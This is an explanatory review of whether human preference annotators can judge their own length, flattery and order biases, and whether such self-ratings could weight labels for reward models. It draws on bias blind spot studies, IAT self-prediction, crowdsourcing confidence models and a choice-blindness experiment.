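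A researcher can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by 0.59, but this also magnifies the uncertainty. If 100 annotators give an observed correlation of 0.10, the corrected value is 0.17, with a 95% interval from about −0.17 to 0.49, so the self-ratings could be useless or fairly good. More probe pairs or more annotators would narrow the interval.

### Are the same people biased each time?

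Averaging over many pairs helps only if annotators have stable differences to measure. Psychologists have looked for such differences in other biases, with mixed results.

Aczel and colleagues gave 1,279 people, mostly Hungarian students, one of two surveys that covered the same 13 biases with different wording. If some people were more biased in general, those who showed one bias would tend to show others. But Cronbach's alpha was only 0.37 for one survey and 0.23 for the other, which means that pairs of tasks correlated about 0.04 and 0.02 on average. Self-ratings on the 14-item questionnaire correlated 0.30. So people describe themselves as if they had a general level of bias, but their answers on the tasks hardly show one. This gap may be partly because each task was a single question scored right or wrong, which is a very noisy measure.

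In a second study, Aczel and colleagues gave 527 people questions on seven biases, with three published versions of each. The wording made a large difference. On questions about sample size, 28% answered one version correctly, 17% another and 82% the third. Each person saw only one version, so the study doesn't show whether the same individuals would have failed all three. Still, a length bias measured on recipes may not carry over to computer code. A test should use the kinds of prompt that annotators will label, and it should measure length, flattery and order biases separately.

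Machulska, Kleinke and Klucken (2022), in *Same same, but different*, tested 79 students in five sessions over seven weeks to see whether bias scores are stable over time. The tasks measured quick reactions to positive and negative material. In the dot-probe task, two pictures appear side by side, then a mark replaces one of them. People who find the mark faster when it replaces the positive picture count as biased towards the positive. Dot-probe scores from different sessions were almost entirely uncorrelated, with 40 test trials per session. Scores were more consistent on a task where students pulled pictures closer or pushed them away. Correlations between sessions ranged from 0.25 to 0.65 with a joystick, but were mostly lower with a touchscreen. Scores on different tasks were mostly unrelated.

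Reaction times are very different from choices between two texts, so these figures don't predict how a length test would perform. But they show that researchers can use a bias task for years even though it can't rank individuals. Machulska and colleagues also point out that low reliability doesn't necessarily mean careless measurement. If a bias affects everyone about equally, a task can show it clearly in the average and still fail to separate one person from another, as in the first row of the table.

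A developer can check whether the measured biases are stable by giving the same annotators a second set of probe pairs a few weeks later. A low correlation between annotators' scores on the two sets would mean that the test was too short, that the annotators hardly differ in bias, or that their biases change.

### Bias that changes during a shift

Writing γ_a as one number per annotator assumes that it doesn't change over time. Zhang and colleagues similarly model each human rater as having a fixed pattern of errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk question this assumption. They use the term "rater state shift" for a lasting change in mood, attention or self-control caused by working conditions.

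The hypothesis is that raters under sustained strain increasingly favour responses that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation. The strain could come from distressing prompts in the preference task itself, or carry over from other work, such as labelling violent or abusive content. The evidence includes no data on preference raters. It consists of reports of psychological strain among content moderators and safety labellers, some of whom may work for the same vendors as preference raters.

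The hypothesis is testable, at least by companies that record who labelled what and when. It predicts that a rater's preference for validating responses grows with exposure to distressing material. A drift toward validating responses within a session would support the hypothesis if the drift remained after accounting for changes in topic, model and instructions, while stable labels would count against it. If the hypothesis is right, raters who work under the same conditions may also shift together, so comparing them with one another would not reveal the change.

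Length bias might also drift, for instance if tired annotators read less closely, though this is a further conjecture. Suppose an annotator's γ is 0.4 in the first hour of a shift and 1.2 in the fourth, so that she picks the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time in the first hour and 77% in the fourth. A test at the start of the shift would miss this increase. Ten probe pairs in each hour would give a better estimate of her average bias, but the standard error of the difference between the first and last hours would be about 1.0, larger than the difference of 0.8. Repeating this over 20 shifts would reduce the standard error to about 0.2, but would require 800 probe pairs for one annotator.

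## Do people who call themselves less biased show less bias?

Psychologists have compared how prone people say they are to a bias with how they behave on tasks that bring it out, and have found little or no relationship. Most of these studies use the blind spot score instead of the self-rating, and many measure each bias with only one or two questions, so they could easily miss a modest link. People are much more accurate when they predict their own reactions to specific things, though this may not help a developer compare one annotator with another.

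### Classic biases

Later work builds on *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012), by West, Meserve and Stanovich. In that study, university students solved problems that tend to produce well-known errors such as anchoring (letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it), outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out) and base-rate neglect (ignoring how common something is in general). The students also read descriptions of the biases and rated how likely they and the average student at their university were to show each one.

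Mandel and colleagues report that students' performance on the tasks was generally unrelated to their overall blind spot or to their blind spot for the bias being tested. Students who claimed to resist anchoring better than their classmates were about as anchored as everyone else. Scopelliti and colleagues likewise report no sign in the study that people with low blind spot scores were less biased.

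West and colleagues found that more able students claimed a larger advantage over their classmates. A reader of the paper reports in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *the new yorker article on cognitive biases*, that the blind spot correlated between 0.10 and 0.26 with four measures of ability and thinking style, including the SAT, a US college admission test. The researchers had chosen biases that earlier work found to be unrelated to ability, to guard against the possibility that these students were simply right about themselves. They concluded that the abler students in their sample were hardly less biased, and attributed the larger claims to able people expecting to do well on anything that looks like an intellectual task.

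The forum reader was not fully persuaded and raised a good objection. The paper tested each bias with a single question, except for anchoring, which had two. On three of the nine questions across its two studies, students with higher SAT scores were less biased. Two of those questions concerned outcome bias and myside bias, the habit of favouring evidence for one's own view. But high scorers did not claim a significantly larger advantage on either of these biases. On this reading, able students were right that they were somewhat less biased overall, but did not know which biases they were better at resisting. Such self-knowledge would be of little use to a developer who wants to reduce one particular bias.

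### Six biases, each rated and tested

The second experiment by Mandel and colleagues covers more kinds of bias. Its 404 Canadian and American participants first did a task for each of six biases and later rated themselves and the average survey respondent on the same six.

The anchoring task asked for the height of the tallest redwood tree. Participants first said whether it was taller or shorter than a given height, which was 85 feet for half of them and 1,000 feet for the other half. Estimates averaged 190 feet in the first group and 845 feet in the second. Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. To test it, participants judged whether two conclusions followed logically. Only one did, so a perfect reasoner would say yes once. Participants with believable conclusions ("cars have a motor") said yes 1.71 times on average, and those with unbelievable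 ones ("whales can walk") 0.43 times. The other tasks covered outcome bias, self-serving bias, the halo effect and the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of two things to be more likely than one of them alone.

Each participant saw only one version of each task, so the researchers could not calculate individual bias scores. Instead, they tested whether the gap between the two versions was smaller among people who claimed a larger advantage over others on that bias. For example, if people who claim to be much less prone to anchoring than others are right, the 85-foot and 1,000-foot anchors should produce more similar estimates among them than among other participants.

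This happened only for the halo effect (p = 0.021). Participants read about a hard-working professor who treated students either warmly or coldly, then rated how much they agreed that the professor was good-looking. The two groups' ratings differed by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale, and the difference shrank by about 0.14 for each extra point on the blind-spot score. The researchers found no significant link for the other five biases (all p > 0.14).

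One success in six is weak evidence. Even if no blind spot were related to its bias, at least one of six independent tests would give a p-value this low about 12% of the time. The paper's text also describes the usual halo effect, but its table shows higher ratings of the professor's looks in the group that, according to the appendix, read about the cold professor, which would be the reverse. The most likely explanation is that someone swapped the labels.

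The tasks could still detect differences related to ability. Participants also answered ten reasoning questions, and those who got more right showed less anchoring, outcome bias and belief bias. The anchoring gap was about 367 feet smaller for someone who answered all ten correctly than for someone who answered none correctly. People who did better on these questions also tended to have slightly larger blind spots, with a correlation of 0.20. Mandel and colleagues checked the three biases related to ability and found no evidence that these people claimed less bias because they had less.

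### The 14-item scale and tests of decision-making

Scopelliti and colleagues used longer tests. One hundred people completed the 14-item bias scale and then six tests of decision-making, on which higher scores mean better decisions. The framing test, for instance, asks 14 questions in two wordings each and checks whether the wording changes the answer. The correlations with the blind spot score were all close to zero:

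| Test | Reliability of the test | Correlation with blind spot score |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting changes in wording (framing) | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Ignoring money already spent (sunk costs) | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Knowing how much one knows | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Judging risks consistently | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| Judging what one's peers approve of | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Applying rules for choosing products | 0.50 | 0.02 |

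All six correlations are positive, so people who claimed to be less biased than others did very slightly better. With 100 people, though, the 95% interval for even the largest correlation, 0.14, runs from about −0.06 to 0.33. Correcting that correlation for the unreliability of both measures raises it only to about 0.21. A developer would also be asking a narrower question, because these correlations relate a general claim, averaged over 14 mostly social biases, to skills that the scale mostly doesn't mention.

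A different group of 101 people took the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The blind spot score correlated −0.23 with the number of correct answers, so people who claimed to be less biased tended to fall for the tempting answers more often. Scopelliti and colleagues suggest that people who trust their first intuition on a puzzle may also trust their first impression of themselves.

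That result has not held up well in other studies. West and colleagues found a small correlation in the opposite direction, about 0.10 in each of their two studies, and Mandel and colleagues found a positive correlation of 0.20 with reasoning ability in both of their experiments. All these figures are small, so together they give a developer no reason to expect annotators with high blind spot scores to reason better or worse.

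### Evidence that the claims are partly true

The best evidence for the claims comes from the experiment by Scopelliti and colleagues in which some participants read a warning about explaining behaviour by character and others read an unrelated article. All 297 participants then answered nine questions designed to elicit this error. Among those who read the unrelated article, each extra point on the blind spot score was associated with about 14% fewer errors.

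This test had advantages over the others. It used nine questions to measure one bias, everyone answered all nine, and the resulting score was fairly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.80. The bias was also one of the 14 on the scale, although the blind spot score was an average across all 14.

The reported p-values are too small, which makes the result look stronger than it is. The researchers used a Poisson regression, a method for counts that assumes the variance equals the mean, but here the variance was 7.5 and the mean 4.2. A rough correction raises the p-value for the link between blind spot and bias from about 0.001 to about 0.01, which is still reasonably good evidence. In the units used by the other studies, the link is comparable to a correlation of about −0.2.

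Among participants who had read the warning, there was no link. The difference between the two groups is uncertain, because the rough correction raises its p-value from the reported 0.03 to near 0.09. If the difference is real, annotation guidelines could remove whatever link there was, since they often warn annotators about the same biases that a developer would ask about.

People who claim to be less biased can also be less accurate. In another experiment by the same researchers, 178 people estimated the weights of 30 household objects from pictures and dimensions. After each guess, they saw what they believed was another participant's estimate and could revise their own. People with blind spot scores one standard deviation above average moved 16% of the way towards the other estimate, while those one standard deviation below average moved 22%. Combining your own estimate with someone else's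 usually improves accuracy, so the people who claimed less bias made worse use of the information.

In this one set of experiments, people with high blind spot scores made fewer errors about character, made more errors on puzzles and used other people's estimates less. These results give no basis for guessing whether a high score goes with more or less length bias, if it predicts length bias at all.

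### How much could these studies have missed?

A non-significant result means little if the study had a poor chance of finding the effect. For the design that Mandel and colleagues used, in which each person sees one of two versions, the expected test statistic is roughly

t = ρ × (τ / σ) × √n / 2

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between people's blind spots and their true susceptibility to the bias. τ (tau) is the standard deviation of susceptibility, which measures how much the version's effect varies from person to person. σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of answers among people who saw the same version, and n is the number of participants.

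If ρ is 0.3 and τ is half of σ, the expected t with 404 people is about 1.5, below the 1.96 or so needed for significance. A study of this size would then detect the link only about a third of the time. Across six biases we would expect two significant results, so finding one is unsurprising. Detecting the link for a given bias 80% of the time would take about 1,400 people. The value of τ is a guess, since we cannot estimate it from this design, but the calculation shows that the experiment does not rule out a correlation of 0.3.

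A strong correlation is unlikely, because if ρ were 0.7 under the same assumptions, the expected t would be about 3.5 and nearly all of the six tests should have succeeded.

Testing the blind spot score instead of the self-rating also makes any link between the self-rating and measured bias harder to detect. Suppose that the self-rating correlates 0.3 with measured bias, and that people's ratings of others add nothing to the prediction. The self-rating and the blind spot score correlate at only about −0.66, so the blind spot score would correlate about −0.20 with measured bias. A researcher would then need about 190 people instead of 85 to have a good chance of detecting the correlation, even with an individual bias score for everyone.

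So the most useful analysis for a developer would relate the self-rating on its own to measured bias. Mandel and colleagues recommend examining the ratings of self and others separately, but they report doing so only for reasoning ability and open-minded thinking, and not for the six bias tasks. Those results show why it matters. The blind spot correlated 0.20 with reasoning ability in both experiments, but for different reasons:

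| | Self-rating and ability | Rating of others and ability |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (653 people) | −0.17 | −0.02 |
| Second experiment (404 people) | 0.01 | 0.20 |

People with higher ability rated themselves as less biased in the first experiment, and rated others as more biased in the second. The correlation between open-minded thinking and the self-rating also weakened, from −0.22 in the first experiment to −0.02 in the second. The experiments used different biases and laid out the questions differently, so the cause of the shift is unclear. A developer who validated self-ratings against ability in the first sample would have found them useless in the second. The data are public, so another researcher could run the missing comparison between self-ratings and the six bias tasks without recruiting new participants.

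### Why might self-ratings be wrong?

Psychologists have proposed two main explanations for the bias blind spot, and they have different implications for weighting.

One reason people misjudge their own bias is that they search their thoughts for signs of it, and many biases leave none. Scopelliti and colleagues give the example of someone who finds a speaker attractive but doesn't remember this influencing how she judged his speaking, so she concludes that it didn't. She can't inspect other people's thoughts, so she judges their bias by their behavior, where it is easier to see. An annotator biased toward longer responses would be in the same position. If she searches her memory for the thought "I chose this one because it was longer", she will probably find "I chose this one because it was more thorough" instead.

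Pronin and Kugler (2007) tested this explanation in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*. As Mandel and colleagues describe it, participants rated how much they had tried to get inside their own or other people's heads, and how much they had considered how people in general behave. They reported relying more on introspection for themselves and more on general behaviour for others.

Mandel and colleagues asked the same questions and got a weaker result. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their reliance on introspection at 4.38 when judging themselves and 4.35 when judging others. They rated their reliance on general behaviour at 4.67 for themselves and 4.80 for others, so they said they relied more on behaviour in both cases, but by a smaller margin for themselves. Relying relatively more on introspection for oneself correlated only 0.11 with the blind spot, which accounts for about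 1% of the variation. This weak correlation does not refute the explanation, because these answers are also self-reports. If people have poor access to how they form judgements, they may also be wrong about how they assessed their own bias.

Mandel and colleagues favour an explanation based on the wording of the questions. The descriptions begin with phrases such as "Psychologists have found that people tend to", and respondents then rate how biased the average respondent is. Someone who believes the description will naturally give a high number. But a statement about people in general implies nothing about a particular person, so respondents feel freer to choose a different number when they rate themselves.

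If this is right, ratings of others should mostly fall above the midpoint of the scale and vary less than self-ratings. Both predictions held. In the first experiment, 74% of participants rated others above the midpoint on average, and 50% rated themselves above it. In the second, the figures were 78% and 62%. Self-ratings varied more than ratings of others for every bias in both experiments.

These findings fit the wording explanation but support it only weakly. Self-ratings would probably vary more under any explanation, because each person rates a different self while everyone rates the same average respondent. And a larger share of high ratings for others is little more than the blind spot itself. Mandel and colleagues also cite an early survey by Pronin and colleagues in which students also rated their parents. The students generally saw no more bias in a parent than in themselves, as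 one would expect if the description mainly affects ratings of people in general. But they may also have been as generous to their parents as to themselves.

Weighting is useful only if differences between people's answers carry information. If the wording explanation is right, ratings of the average annotator partly reflect the questionnaire's wording, and subtracting them to get the blind spot score adds noise, so the developer should use the self-rating instead. If the introspection explanation is right, the self-rating is itself flawed, because annotators base it on evidence that doesn't show their bias. Both explanations could be right, in which case switching from the blind spot score to the self-rating removes only one source of error.

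### Predicting one's own reactions

People are much better at predicting their results on the Implicit Association Test (IAT). In this test, participants use two keys to sort words or pictures into categories as fast as they can. If someone is faster when "men" and "career" share a key than when "women" and "career" do, the test counts this as an association between men and careers. The philosophy article *A Patchier Picture Still* recounts a study by Hahn and colleagues (2014), in which people could predict differences in their IAT results before taking the tests, although many psychologists have regarded such associations as hidden from the person who has them.

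Later studies support this. In *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, participants predicted their scores on five IATs about gender, such as mathematics against language and sports against arts. The coefficient linking each person's predictions to their scores averaged 0.63. It was still 0.60 after controlling for the stereotypes that participants openly endorsed, so they were not just repeating those opinions. *Awareness and Calibration* describes a similar test with baked goods. The correlation between a person's predictions and scores had a median of 0.59 but a mean of 0.41, because some participants predicted much less accurately than the rest.

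These figures are far higher than any correlation between a blind spot and a bias task, but they measure only how well a person can predict which of her own scores will be high and which will be low. Weighting depends on knowing which annotators are more biased than others, and people's answers can be useless for that even when they predict their own high and low scores well.

Imagine that two annotators, Cara and Dev, each judge 20 probe pairs for three biases. They predict how often they will choose the longer response, the more flattering response and the response shown first:

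| | Longer | More flattering | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction (the same for both) | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| Cara's actual choices | 18 | 16 | 14 |
| Dev's actual choices | 14 | 12 | 10 |

Both annotators predict their own pattern perfectly, so the within-person correlation is 1 for each. But Cara is much more biased than Dev on every feature, and their predictions are identical, so a developer who weighted them by their predictions would give them the same weight.

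Shared knowledge can also produce a good within-person result. On average, participants in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* associated men with sports, careers and mathematics, and women with arts, family and language. Anyone who knows these stereotypes could predict much of this pattern without any insight into her own mind. This explanation seems less convincing for baked goods, where tastes differ more, though some are popular with nearly everyone. Researchers can distinguish self-insight from shared knowledge by checking whether people's predictions fit their own scores better than they fit a stranger's scores.

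Whether the IAT measures a hidden bias is also debatable. *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* reviews evidence that race IAT scores and ordinary questionnaires may reflect the same underlying attitude. If so, people can predict their scores because the test captures preferences they already know they have. An annotator who mistakes padding for thoroughness doesn't know they prefer padding, so they can't predict their bias in the same way.

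### What might carry over to annotators

The IAT studies may have had better results than the blind spot studies for several reasons. IAT participants predicted their reactions to particular things, such as a type of baked good, while the blind spot questionnaires describe an abstract tendency. They compared several of their own reactions, which doesn't require knowing anything about other people. They may also have been able to feel the reaction while predicting it, as when someone imagines a pastry and notices that she wants it. People can't feel an anchor affecting their estimate of a tree's height when they imagine making one.

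By this reasoning, annotators should be better at predicting some of their biases than others. An annotator can notice whether a flattering response appeals to her. She can also notice that a long response looks impressive, although she may attribute this to its content. Order probably produces no feeling, since a response seems the same to her whether she reads it first or second. These are guesses based on reaction-time tests, and nobody appears to have checked them with preference labels.

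The timing of the question may also matter. The philosopher Jules Holroyd holds that people infer their implicit attitudes from watching their own behaviour. *A Patchier Picture Still* objects that participants predicted their scores before taking the test, when they had no behaviour to watch. But people arrive at a test with years of experience of their own reactions, so Holroyd could still be right. If she is, annotators would have little evidence to draw on when they join a project, and a developer would do better to ask them after a few hundred labels.

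Participants in the study by Mandel and colleagues rated themselves after finishing all six tasks, but this experience did not obviously help them judge their own bias. Each had seen only one version of each task, so someone who had answered only the 1,000-foot question could not observe that she would have given a lower estimate if asked about 85 feet. An annotator sees long and short responses side by side, so she can notice that she tends to choose long ones, but she can't as easily tell how often they were better.

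A study should ask annotators for specific predictions after some practice, such as how many times they will choose the longer response in 20 probe pairs. It should then report how well these predictions correlate with measured bias across annotators.

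## Do annotators' reports about themselves predict the quality of their labels?

No published study appears to have asked annotators how biased they are and compared the answers with the biases in their preference labels. Researchers have studied other self-reports from annotators, including how much they know, how sure they are of a label and what they think of AI. Most of these studies used tasks with correct answers, so they measured accuracy rather than bias itself.

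Annotators' reports about a specific judgement predict its accuracy to some extent, as do their attitudes to AI, which they can report without assessing themselves. Their broad claims of knowledge are worse predictors.

### Claims of knowledge

Samimi, Ravana and colleagues, in *Effects of objective and subjective competence*, compared three self-reports with the accuracy of the judgements they referred to. Workers on the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower judged whether web documents were relevant to a search topic. After each judgement, they rated their knowledge of the topic, the difficulty of the judgement and their confidence in it, from 1 to 4. A judgement counted as correct if it matched that of an official assessor from TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations. The researchers discarded work that came with a very low score on a vocabulary test, which left 1,276 judgements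 by 147 workers. The share of correct judgements at each rating was:

| Rating | Knowledge of the topic | Difficulty | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 66% | 80% | 47% |
| 2 | 75% | 69% | 60% |
| 3 | 71% | 63% | 69% |
| 4 (highest) | 60% | 57% | 73% |

Workers who claimed the most knowledge of a topic were the least accurate, but the relationship was weak. The counts behind the table imply a correlation with accuracy of −0.06 for claimed knowledge, compared with −0.16 for difficulty and 0.12 for confidence.

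Samimi and colleagues suggest that the workers who claimed the most knowledge may have overrated themselves, or may have been opinionated enough to disagree with the official assessor. The second explanation is plausible, because two TREC assessors agree with each other only 70–80% of the time. It would be even harder to rule out with preference labels, which usually have no official answer.

The vocabulary test was a better guide to label quality. Workers who scored 9 or 10 out of 10 were right 76% of the time, compared with 62% for those who scored between 4 and 8. The test has ten multiple-choice questions and takes hardly more effort than a questionnaire about bias.

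The difficulty ratings look promising too, but their link to errors probably comes partly from the documents. If everyone finds a document hard and judges it badly, difficulty ratings will predict errors without showing which workers are more reliable and so should get more weight.

Self-ratings of knowledge may work better when the topic is narrow. In *Effects of Expertise Assessment on the Quality of Task Routing*, ul Hassan, O'Riain and Curry asked 11 volunteers to rate their knowledge of 42 film genres and 26 to rate their knowledge of 14 film stars. The volunteers then checked facts, such as whether Tom Hanks was born in Concord, California. The researchers assigned each new question to one person, chosen either by self-rating or by score on earlier test questions.

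Choosing people by test score gave the most correct answers. Choosing them by how they rated their own knowledge worked significantly worse for genres than for film stars, because people who rated themselves excellent on a genre often couldn't answer questions about particular films in it. The groups were small, and the few people with the highest ratings may have answered many of the questions, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

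ul Hassan and colleagues also used self-ratings to shorten the test. They skipped test questions on subjects that a person claimed to know little about, which cut the assessment work by 20–50% with only a small loss of accuracy on later questions. A developer could similarly test annotators only for the biases they admit to, but this would be a mistake. Someone who says she knows nothing about Bollywood is probably right. Someone who says that length never sways her may be exactly the person the test should catch.

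### Knowing how well one did

A self-assessment can be informative even when it is wrong, if someone checks it. Gadiraju's dissertation on crowdsourcing, *It's Getting Crowded!* (2017), proposed selecting workers partly by how accurately they assess themselves. He and his colleagues had found that crowd workers often misjudge their own competence and take on tasks too hard for them, even though they want to protect their reputations.

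In outline, such a selection has four steps:

1. Give each worker a short test with known answers.
2. Ask the worker to estimate his or her own score.
3. Compare the estimate with the real score.
4. Select workers who did well and whose estimates were close.

Four invented workers show how this differs from simpler rules. Suppose that a requester wants at least 7 correct answers out of 10, and accepts estimates that are off by no more than one:

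| | Score | Own estimate | Selected by estimate alone | Selected by score alone | Selected by score and accuracy of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 8 | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finn | 8 | 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gita | 4 | 4 | No | No | No |
| Hugo | 4 | 10 | Yes | No | No |

A high estimate does not help a worker pass under the last rule. Hugo fails because his score is low, and Finn fails because he thinks he made no mistakes when he made two.

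Compared with selecting workers by performance alone, Gadiraju's method improved accuracy by over 15% on a sentiment analysis task, in which workers judge the feeling a text expresses, and by nearly 6% on an image validation task. This may be because a score on a short test is partly luck, and a worker's matching estimate of that score is further evidence that they knew the answers. People who can tell when they are unsure may also take more care over those items.

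If the same holds for bias, it would be worth asking annotators to predict how often they will choose the longer response in a set of probe pairs, even if the developer then tests them on those pairs. Their predictions might help the developer identify who will be reliable later. But the developer couldn't weight labels by the accuracy of the predictions alone. An annotator who correctly predicts that she will choose the longer of two equally good responses 18 times out of 20 knows herself well but is still very biased. The method also wouldn't save any testing, because the developer would need the annotators' choices on the probe pairs to check their predictions.

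### Confidence in single labels

In the relevance study, workers were right 73% of the time when they were very confident and 47% of the time when they were not confident. However, they gave 83% of their judgements one of the top two confidence ratings, so they rarely marked a judgement as doubtful.

People also use confidence scales differently. Oyama, Baba and colleagues (2013), in *EM-Based Inference of True Labels Using Confidence Judgments*, developed a way to combine labels when some workers are overconfident and others underconfident. It builds on the Dawid–Skene model, a standard method for estimating the correct labels and each worker's error rates together when nobody knows the correct answers. The model's calculation can start with the majority label for each item and count how often each worker disagrees with it. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to the workers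 who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

Oyama and colleagues used each worker's reported confidence to help infer the correct labels, and estimated how well that confidence reflects the worker's accuracy. In tests on real crowdsourced data, they found that this can improve the inferred labels.

A simplified example shows why it helps to do this separately for each person. Suppose that Ines is right 90% of the time when she says she is sure and 60% of the time when she says she isn't, while Jon is right 70% of the time whatever he says. If there are two possible labels and errors are independent, the best weight for a label is the log-odds that it is right:

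- Ines, sure: ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20
- Ines, unsure: ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41
- Jon, sure or unsure: ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85

When Ines is sure, her label outweighs the combined labels of two annotators like Jon, but when she is unsure, it counts for less than one of theirs. Jon's confidence doesn't affect the weight of his label because it doesn't predict whether he is right.

This is the most developed use of self-reports in labelling, and it doesn't assume the reports are accurate. It would be hard to apply to self-rated bias, though, because a worker rates confidence hundreds of times, which is enough data for the model to estimate what "sure" means when that worker says it, while an annotator rates her length bias only once. A developer can measure annotators' bias to learn what a 3 out of 7 tends to mean across them, but one answer isn't enough to learn what it means for her.

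As with filters based on consensus, if most annotators favour longer responses, one who confidently chooses shorter ones also looks inaccurate and loses weight under this method.

Annotators may also be unable to perceive the difference they are asked to judge. *Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?* gives the example of workers who transcribe a language they don't know and may not hear the distinctions between its sounds. Letting workers skip such items helps only if they realise they are missing something. An annotator who mistakes padding for substance has no reason to skip the pair or report low confidence.

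### Self-ratings in group estimates

The idea of weighting people's judgements by their self-assessments dates from the 1960s. In 1964, Brown and Helmer-Hirschberg of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described an experiment that used experts' ratings of their own competence to calculate a consensus (*Improving the Reliability of Estimates Obtained from a Consensus of Experts*). The experiment used the Delphi method, in which people answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own.

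RAND's researchers later tested the Delphi method with "almanac" questions, which ask for quantities that anyone can look up, and with predictions that they could soon check. RAND's *The Delphi Method, III* analysed whether self-ratings could identify more accurate subgroups. Early experiments had found anonymous feedback only slightly better than face-to-face discussion. Later experiments produced much larger improvements through other changes, including using self-ratings to select more competent subgroups.

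This supports asking people about themselves, because choosing a subgroup and weighting annotators both depend on differences between people. But the ratings were about knowledge, not bias.

Critics have objected that experts' self-ratings may measure ego as much as expertise. The objection is at least as serious when annotators rate their own bias. An expert can admit to knowing little about one country's economy without looking bad, but an annotator who says that flattery sways her is admitting to a flaw in the skill the developer pays her for.

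### Attitudes to AI

Some questions avoid this problem because they don't ask people to judge themselves. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked people six questions about their views on AI and automation, each answered on a scale from 1 to 7. A week later, they invited the same people to an apparently unrelated task.

Each annotator checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions. For each one, they saw a table from a company report and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and said whether the figure was correct. The researchers had actually chosen the figures themselves, without an AI, so that they could control the errors. They made the first three figures either all correct or all wrong, to see whether early impressions mattered, and measured performance on the other seven, of which four were wrong and three were correct.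 The task was completed by 2,784 people, including 1,230 who had taken the survey.

Annotators who were more sceptical of AI missed fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall. The link remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, time spent and the experimental conditions. Neither the early impressions nor a bonus for the most accurate annotators had a clear effect. Beck and colleagues call attitudes to AI the strongest predictor of performance.

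But the sceptics also rejected correct figures more often. This suggests that an attitude to AI partly reflects how readily someone rejects a figure that seems to come from an AI, and not only how well he or she can check it. In that case, the sceptics' advantage depends on the high share of wrong figures in the test. With invented error rates, the ranking reverses when wrong figures are rare:

| | Misses a wrong figure | Rejects a correct figure | Accuracy if 4 in 7 figures are wrong | Accuracy if 1 in 10 figures is wrong |
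|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical annotator | 30% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Trusting annotator | 40% | 25% | 66% | 74% |

The finding is more interesting for the weighting proposal because people's attitude to AI predicted the direction of their errors, as a measure of bias should. People's claims about how biased they are, by contrast, have shown little or no link to the biases that psychologists tested. In the survey, people only had to report their opinion of AI and didn't need to know how it affected their work.

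A developer could try something similar for length by asking annotators how far they agree that "a good answer covers every detail" instead of asking whether long answers sway them. Nobody appears to have tested such questions against measured length bias. An annotator who agrees may also just value thoroughness, and a developer may want the reward model to learn that preference. The emissions task had correct answers, so the researchers could tell when trust in AI led to mistakes. With preference labels, a developer would need probe pairs to tell whether an annotator values useful detail or is swayed by padding.

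The researchers recommend measuring relevant attitudes in advance and choosing a varied group of annotators, rather than giving some annotators' labels less weight. This makes sense if sceptical and trusting annotators err in opposite directions, because their errors would partly cancel out.

An attitude measured once can't account for changes caused by the task. In the same experiment, annotators rejected fewer figures when they had to supply the correct one. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a dissertation that includes this experiment, also reports that annotators became slightly less likely to label statements as hateful or offensive as they worked through a task. This is direct evidence of variation within a person, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk think research on annotators has neglected in favour of more stable characteristics.

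### Awareness of one's own choices

Annotators can report accurately on a preference only if they know what it was. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with a technique called choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice and checks whether they notice. In the original choice blindness experiments, people chose between photographs of faces and failed to notice 87% of the swaps.

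Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific and gave each 20 pairs of AI responses from Anthropic's public preference data. After choosing the better response in a pair, participants often saw a new page that showed only one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to justify the choice. On four of the 20 pairs, the page showed the response they had rejected.

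Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, with a 95% interval from 86% to 94%. Of the 50 participants, 39 reported none of their four swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then swapped in the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

The 91% figure probably overstates how often people were unaware. Two language models read the justifications and counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said they had not chosen the response shown. Someone who noticed but assumed they had misclicked, or just wanted to finish and get paid, would count as not noticing. Some participants' justifications described the response they had originally chosen, which suggests that they partly remembered it. Many choices may also have been close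 calls, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time.

The experiment shows that people can give plausible reasons for a choice they didn't make. It doesn't show that the original labels were wrong. Participants never chose between the same two responses again, so their preferences may have been stable even though they forgot them. Ghafouri and colleagues claim more broadly that annotators often construct a preference on the spot or answer without having one. If so, annotators may have little to look back on when someone asks about their habits.

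This is a problem for asking annotators after each label whether length influenced their choice. The question relies on a fresh memory of the decision, but that memory may contain only the reasons that seem sensible. Wu cites an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and people explained their choices by nonexistent differences between the stockings. An annotator with an order bias would probably also explain her choice by the content of the responses.

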